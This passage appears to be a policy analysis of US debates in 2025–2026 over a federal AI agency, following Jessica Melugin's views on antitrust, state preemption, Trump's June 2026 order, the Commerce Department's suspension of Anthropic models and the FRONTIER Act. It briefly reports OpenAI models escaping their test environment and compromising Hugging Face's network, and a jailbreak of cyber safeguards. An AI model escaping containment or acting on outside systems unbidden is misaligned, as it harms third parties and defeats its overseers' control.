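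A new agency's work would also overlap with that of existing agencies. The FTC already polices deceptive claims about AI, and the FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. The AI Now Institute says Congress would have to transfer some of this work or require the agencies to cooperate, and would also have to define an AI company. A definition that covered every firm that builds an AI system for its own use would include Walmart. AI also has no single point of entry to the market comparable to FDA approval.

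Another way to reduce the risk is to regulate without a central authority. An article in The Conversation, written after Altman's 2023 testimony, warned that technology companies might compromise a new agency, and proposed licensing independent auditors instead of developers. R Street would go further and leave most governance to private standards bodies and insurers, which would compete to be seen as reliable. But a private body can also become too friendly with the companies that pay it. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as a model, which is an awkward choice because, before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated and gave many bad securities top marks.

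### The 2025 testimony on competition

Most of Melugin's testimony concerned antitrust. In her written statement, which CEI published as *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State*, she asked regulators to show "humility", arguing that antitrust enforcers can predict the future no better than anyone else. This is the same knowledge problem, applied to officials who decide whether a merger will harm competition years from now.

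Melugin gave two examples from the computer industry. The government's suit against IBM lasted 13 years before officials abandoned it, and in the Microsoft case, she said, innovation "largely rendered the charges moot." Both show how hard it is for courts to keep up with technology. But an appeals court found in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, and later innovation does not show that the conduct was harmless. The IBM suit also complicates the case for dealing with AI case by case under existing law, because if a single suit can take 13 years, people who fear fast-moving harms have a reason to want rules in advance.

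Melugin also made a broader comparison with Europe. The United States had eight of the world's ten most valuable technology companies and Europe had none, which she attributed to lighter regulation and a consumer-focused approach to antitrust. However, most of the American companies were already dominant before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the two economies differ in their capital markets and languages. Coniglio, who made a similar comparison, called antitrust only part of the reason. Melugin had a stronger argument when she said that American companies had delayed AI products in Europe because they were unsure whether they could comply with its rules. Such delays are a direct drawback of regulation, but they don't by themselves show whether the rules prevented any harm.

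She gave three signs of strong competition in AI. OpenAI had been a newcomer when it launched ChatGPT and was still ahead of much larger companies. The technology giants planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year, which she thought complacent monopolists would not do. Open-source models let small developers build on the work of large ones. Chilson added that 11 developers had produced models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024, and that prices for using leading models had fallen by 80 or 90 percent.

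Bedoya replied that startups also need chips and cloud computing. He cited an FTC staff report from January 2025 on three partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. The agreements required developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services. One provider wrote in an internal document that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed computing power. Melugin's evidence shows vigorous competition among the companies that already have such resources. It is less informative about whether a newcomer can get them, and spending of $300 billion a year could itself be a barrier to entry.

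Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked Melugin why the industry had gone from wanting regulation to opposing it, and described her as a lobbyist with industry funding. She said she was not a lobbyist, and he moved on before she could answer his question. She told another member that she was not there to argue for "no regulatory or legal reaction to AI," and she accepted that Congress might need to revisit privacy and copyright law.

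### Preemption and the gap it could leave

Melugin did ask the subcommittee to consider one large step, preempting state AI laws so that federal law would override them. She warned that developers could face more than 50 different sets of rules while their Chinese rivals faced no such hurdle.

She judged the Trump administration partly by this standard. In July 2025, in *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*, she called the plan "a mixed bag." She praised its resistance to state regulation and its review of FTC actions that might discourage investment. But she asked who would decide which AI outputs were "woke" and which merely expressed a minority opinion, and she thought the administration had "too much faith in what can be predicted and funded efficiently." Her doubts about officials' ability to predict the future therefore applied to Republican plans as well as to Biden's.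 Her colleague Ryan Young warned that companies might find it more profitable to court export subsidies than to improve their technology, which would be a form of favoritism even without a new regulator.

CEI was more emphatic in *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the White House science office later that year. It called preemption "likely the single best thing Congress could do" to promote AI's potential, and said that much of AI was interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Melugin and Alex Reinauer signed the comments, but the document states that it represents CEI's views, not those of any individual. CEI counted about 1,000 AI-related bills enacted or pending in the states. Such counts overstate the burden because many bills never become law and many that do are narrow.

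On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. In *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*, Melugin supported preempting "most" state AI regulation and asked Congress to codify the approach. That request fits her earlier complaint that Biden had bypassed Congress. Legislation was also needed because a president cannot cancel a state statute by order alone.

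Congress had already rejected a House proposal to bar states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Its supporters shortened the ban to five years, tied it to broadband funding and exempted generally applicable laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The institute says the provision would have replaced targeted state regulation "with nothing."

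The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that existing law already covers many cases of fraud and discrimination. This is a good argument for ordinary harms, provided that preemption is narrow. Much of the law Melugin relies on, including most injury and contract law, comes from the states. Broad federal preemption could weaken the remedies that are supposed to make a new agency unnecessary, so an exemption for general laws is very important to her position.

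It would not preserve state laws written specifically for frontier models. If Congress canceled a state's requirement that developers publish safety plans or report serious incidents, fraud law would not replace it. Melugin has not said which state rules fall outside her "most."

The Constitution may also limit Congress's power to preempt state laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Congress has usually replaced the state laws it preempted with a substantive federal rule. It adds that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. Such a scheme would not require a new agency, because Congress could write the duties into a statute and leave enforcement to the Justice Department or the FTC.

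Even so, some legislators seeking a national standard have returned to the idea of a federal institution. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell that would establish CAISI in law and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. The foundation thinks this could implicitly preempt state laws. That seems doubtful, because voluntary advice gives a court little reason to strike down a binding state rule. If Congress wants to replace the states' frontier laws with its own requirements, it will have to decide who receives the developers' reports and who checks them.

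## 2026: federal review of AI models without a new agency

The executive branch started reviewing frontier models in 2026, before Congress had decided who should do it. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and several of President Trump's senior advisers saw a national security emergency. In early May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the review they were planning to the FDA's approval of new drugs. Taken literally, the comparison meant that models would need government approval before release, a requirement CEI had asked Congress to reject.

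The White House soon backed away from the comparison. Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down Hassett's remark and that a later draft of the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a White House science council, worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory anyway. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta each spoke to him. He said the order "could have been a blocker."

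The draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before release, if the developer agreed. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have tested them in secret. Görgen objects that this had little in common with the FDA, which Congress created by statute. The FDA takes public comment on its rules and publishes its evaluations, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

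Trump signed a milder version on June 2. Under its framework, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a planned release, and classified tests of the model's cyber abilities determine whether the framework covers it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order states that nothing in the framework authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. As written, the order therefore mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

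### Melugin and Crews on the June order

In a two-sentence response in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Melugin said that the order "wisely stops short" of requiring licenses but warned that regulators could still use it to overreach later. She wanted Congress to deliberate "very carefully" on how to balance safety with innovation and American competitiveness. As with Biden's order, she thought the decision belonged to Congress, but she did not say what Congress should decide.

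Her colleague Wayne Crews, whose statement appears beside hers, also welcomed the order's rejection of licensing but was more worried about what remained. He objected to the government's growing part in identifying frontier models, choosing "trusted partners" and coordinating releases. Officials who choose the partners give them a commercial advantage even if nobody needs a license. A bank that gets a powerful model early, for instance, can repair its software before criminals have the same tool, while other banks have to wait. Crews called the wider trend of fusing government priorities with private innovation "misalignment by design." He added that the government is not a neutral judge of AI safety, since it also funds, buys and regulates the technology and uses it in war.

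CEI's *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, an earlier post from the spring that Melugin did not write, goes further than either statement. It criticizes a Senate draft for writing CAISI into law and warns that "discrete sectoral regulation of AI" would be an unwelcome next step. It argues that the best federal statute would say that "for the most part, the federal government is prohibited from regulating AI." That position is hard to reconcile with CEI's advice to Congress a year earlier to rely on existing regulatory frameworks, and it differs from Melugin's testimony that she had not come to argue against any legal response to AI. Opponents of a new agency within CEI include both people who would use existing agencies and people who would rather restrain those agencies too.

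### The Commerce Department acts

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department separately directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Five Democratic senators described these events in an August 3 letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

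The department cited national security but did not disclose the specific concern. Later accounts described a narrow "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that another company had apparently alerted the department to a loophole in the limits on finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic and the department then negotiated privately for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

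OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, under similar constraints. At the government's request, it first released the model on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI had agreed to these limits, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government was by then deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it.

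The order's promise about licensing did not prevent any of this, because the clause governs how the order's own section on frontier models is read and takes no power away from the Commerce Department under other laws. Export controls usually govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls applying them to the mere use of a model unprecedented. The Brennan Center notes that the order gave the department only a consultative role in developing the classified tests.

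The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Developers preparing new models and their customers therefore could not look up the rules.

These events support Melugin's warning about overreach, probably sooner than she expected. An official with a broad statute and no published standard could shut down a product worldwide in an afternoon. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Politico report in which AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with CEI, also worries about giving officials this discretion. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly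 names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee.

But the Commerce Department is an existing agency and was applying existing law, so the government was involved in release decisions even without a new regulator. The officials' main tool was a ban on foreign users, which became a ban on all users because checking nationality was difficult in practice. If Congress had given them a power designed for AI releases, they might have been able to require a fix to the safeguards and leave the rest of the service running.

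Several critics of the action did not deny that the government might need the power, but wanted better rules for it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, through a "clear, rules-based process" free of political favoritism. The digital rights group EFF called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" but said the cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation.

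A new agency could provide such a process, with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal, but so could a statute that imposed the same duties on the Commerce Department. A separate commission would not necessarily be safer from political pressure, since Trump had removed Democratic members of the FTC. The events of June are strong evidence for written procedures but much weaker evidence about which office should follow them.

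### Foresight and company incentives

Melugin explained her views more fully on the radio that June, in response to an essay by Senator Hawley in The Free Press. According to a summary by Chicago's Morning Answer, she thought Hawley raised legitimate questions but reached the wrong answer. She argued that politicians of both parties who want the government in charge exaggerate their ability to foresee the future, remove risk or direct a technology better than the people who understand it. She also said that anyone uneasy about Elon Musk controlling AI should be far more uneasy about the Chinese Communist Party controlling it.

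She based part of her case on the government's general record, doubting that officials who had run up $40 trillion in debt and left Social Security and Medicare short of money would manage AI better than markets. That record is a reason for caution about large programs, but it is weak evidence about whether a small team of engineers can test a model for cyber skills. Congress fails to balance its budget partly because of what voters will accept, a constraint that doesn't prevent any competent tester from finding a bad result.

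Age verification is the usual proposal for protecting children in cases like that of the suicidal teenager Hawley had described. Melugin pointed out that a company cannot identify the children among its users without also checking the adults. It would have to collect personal information from nearly everyone, which would attract thieves, and she thought the requirement would probably violate the First Amendment. She preferred to leave the decision to parents, who know their own children and already have controls on phones and other devices. The trade-off is real, but it applies only to age verification. A rule barring chatbots from discussing methods of suicide, for example, would not require companies to check users' ages.

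Melugin cited Anthropic as evidence that companies have their own reasons to be careful. Its newest model redirected questions about bioweapons or software exploits to an older version. The company had also given about 200 organizations access to the model before its public release so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. She saw these steps as what companies do when they have a powerful product, a moral duty and customers who expect responsible behavior. The staged release is good evidence for her argument, because no statute required it and it partly benefited people who would never buy the model. The guardrails are weaker evidence, because a jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards reportedly prompted the Commerce action.

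In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a mechanism that Melugin could have cited. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says that customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. But he thinks commercial competition also pushes companies toward carelessness, and he wants Congress to legislate.

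Incentives can also fail when a company means to be careful, because a developer that wants to avoid a disaster may still not know how to contain its own system. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their testing environment and, without being instructed to, compromised the network of another company, Hugging Face. Melugin's argument about the limits of foresight applies here to companies as much as to officials, and outside testing might catch errors that the developer has missed.

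David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, rejects relying on incentives at all. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had likened outside monitors at his company to bank examiners. Karpf replies that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank. That seems right about a company determined to ignore its monitors. Even without penalties, however, a critical public report can drive away a company's customers and staff, which is the kind of pressure Melugin has in mind.

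Melugin also argues that caution can delay benefits nobody has yet imagined. *How AI is already improving lives*, a 2026 op-ed she wrote with Nighohossian, mentions a Mayo Clinic system that can detect cancer up to three years earlier than current methods. They recall that few people foresaw the app economy when the iPhone appeared, and urge lawmakers not to "act out of fear." They also say that leading models double their capabilities every four months. If that is true, the models would be eight times as capable after a year, and past experience with slower technologies would be a less reliable guide to their dangers as well as their benefits.

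### What Congress could do instead

The five senators who wrote in August asked for a public framework set in statute. They wanted the administration to explain which standards and legal powers it used, who made the decisions, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. They argued partly on commercial grounds that if access to an American model can end without notice, customers will hesitate to build it into important work and may choose Chinese models instead. They reported that the stock of one Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the June 12 action. The senators did not ask for a new agency in their letter, and a law giving the Commerce Department clear criteria and deadlines would address most of their questions.

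Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already offered a possible framework. On June 4 they published a discussion draft for comment (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would establish CAISI by statute inside the Commerce Department to evaluate American and foreign systems and develop mostly voluntary guidelines and standards. Developers would not need a license. Licensed private auditors would check whether frontier developers were following the law and whether their precautions were adequate.

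The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must cause this harm by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

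This comes close to the cost-benefit comparison that CEI demands of any new rule, but the comparison is hard to make. An auditor who puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at one in 10,000 gets an expected loss of $100 million. At one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion, and there is no record of past disasters to help choose between the estimates. Melugin's doubts about prediction apply whether a federal official or a private auditor makes the calculation.

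On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, place heavier duties on larger developers, and replace differing state rules with a single national standard, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said the bill tied coverage to large investments in AI research and development and would reach only a handful of companies. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* reports that it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

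The bill would give Melugin the national standard and the congressional decision she has asked for, without creating a new agency or making developers seek permission for each release. It would also make permanent the sort of emergency power that the Commerce Department improvised in June, though with a statutory test for using it. Someone who accepts her case against licensing could reasonably support or oppose the bill, depending on how much they trust the department to keep to that test.

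Amodei asked for more on November 30. He rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. His outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that he suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. The leading laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September to police themselves, but Amodei argues that only a legal mandate can ensure every company complies.

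Congress could assign these tasks to CAISI and the Commerce Department, so his plan does not strictly need a new agency either. But whoever held the power to stop a training run would need far more expertise and staff than an office that publishes voluntary guidelines. That power would amount to licensing if developers needed clearance before each run, but it would be closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency provision if officials could intervene only after finding a specific danger.

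Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," the charge that Melugin's allies had made against Altman's proposed licensing agency in 2023. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially when a company sells a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building for their own use. His objection is strong if each of those models needs its own risk assessment and audit, but weak if the law covers only a few frontier developers. Such a law would exempt all other developers, however, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

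Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the clearest recent demand for a new agency. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that in September 2026 Casar called for a pause on the most dangerous frontier research while Congress set up a federal agency to "protect American safety." Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were meanwhile negotiating a bill that could require government approval before companies launched certain models. Such a rule would be preclearance even if an existing department gave the approval, and Melugin's arguments would apply to it in full. At the same event, Sacks answered the demands for regulation much as Melugin might have, saying that existing rules already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools.

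Proposals like Casar's may get more attention from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that a bill could get an unfavorable response from the White House. Melugin appears to have said nothing in public about these proposals. In late November, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's list of her work included pieces on children's online safety and competition policy that were newer than her June remarks, but no later statement on the Commerce action, the FRONTIER Act or a federal AI agency.
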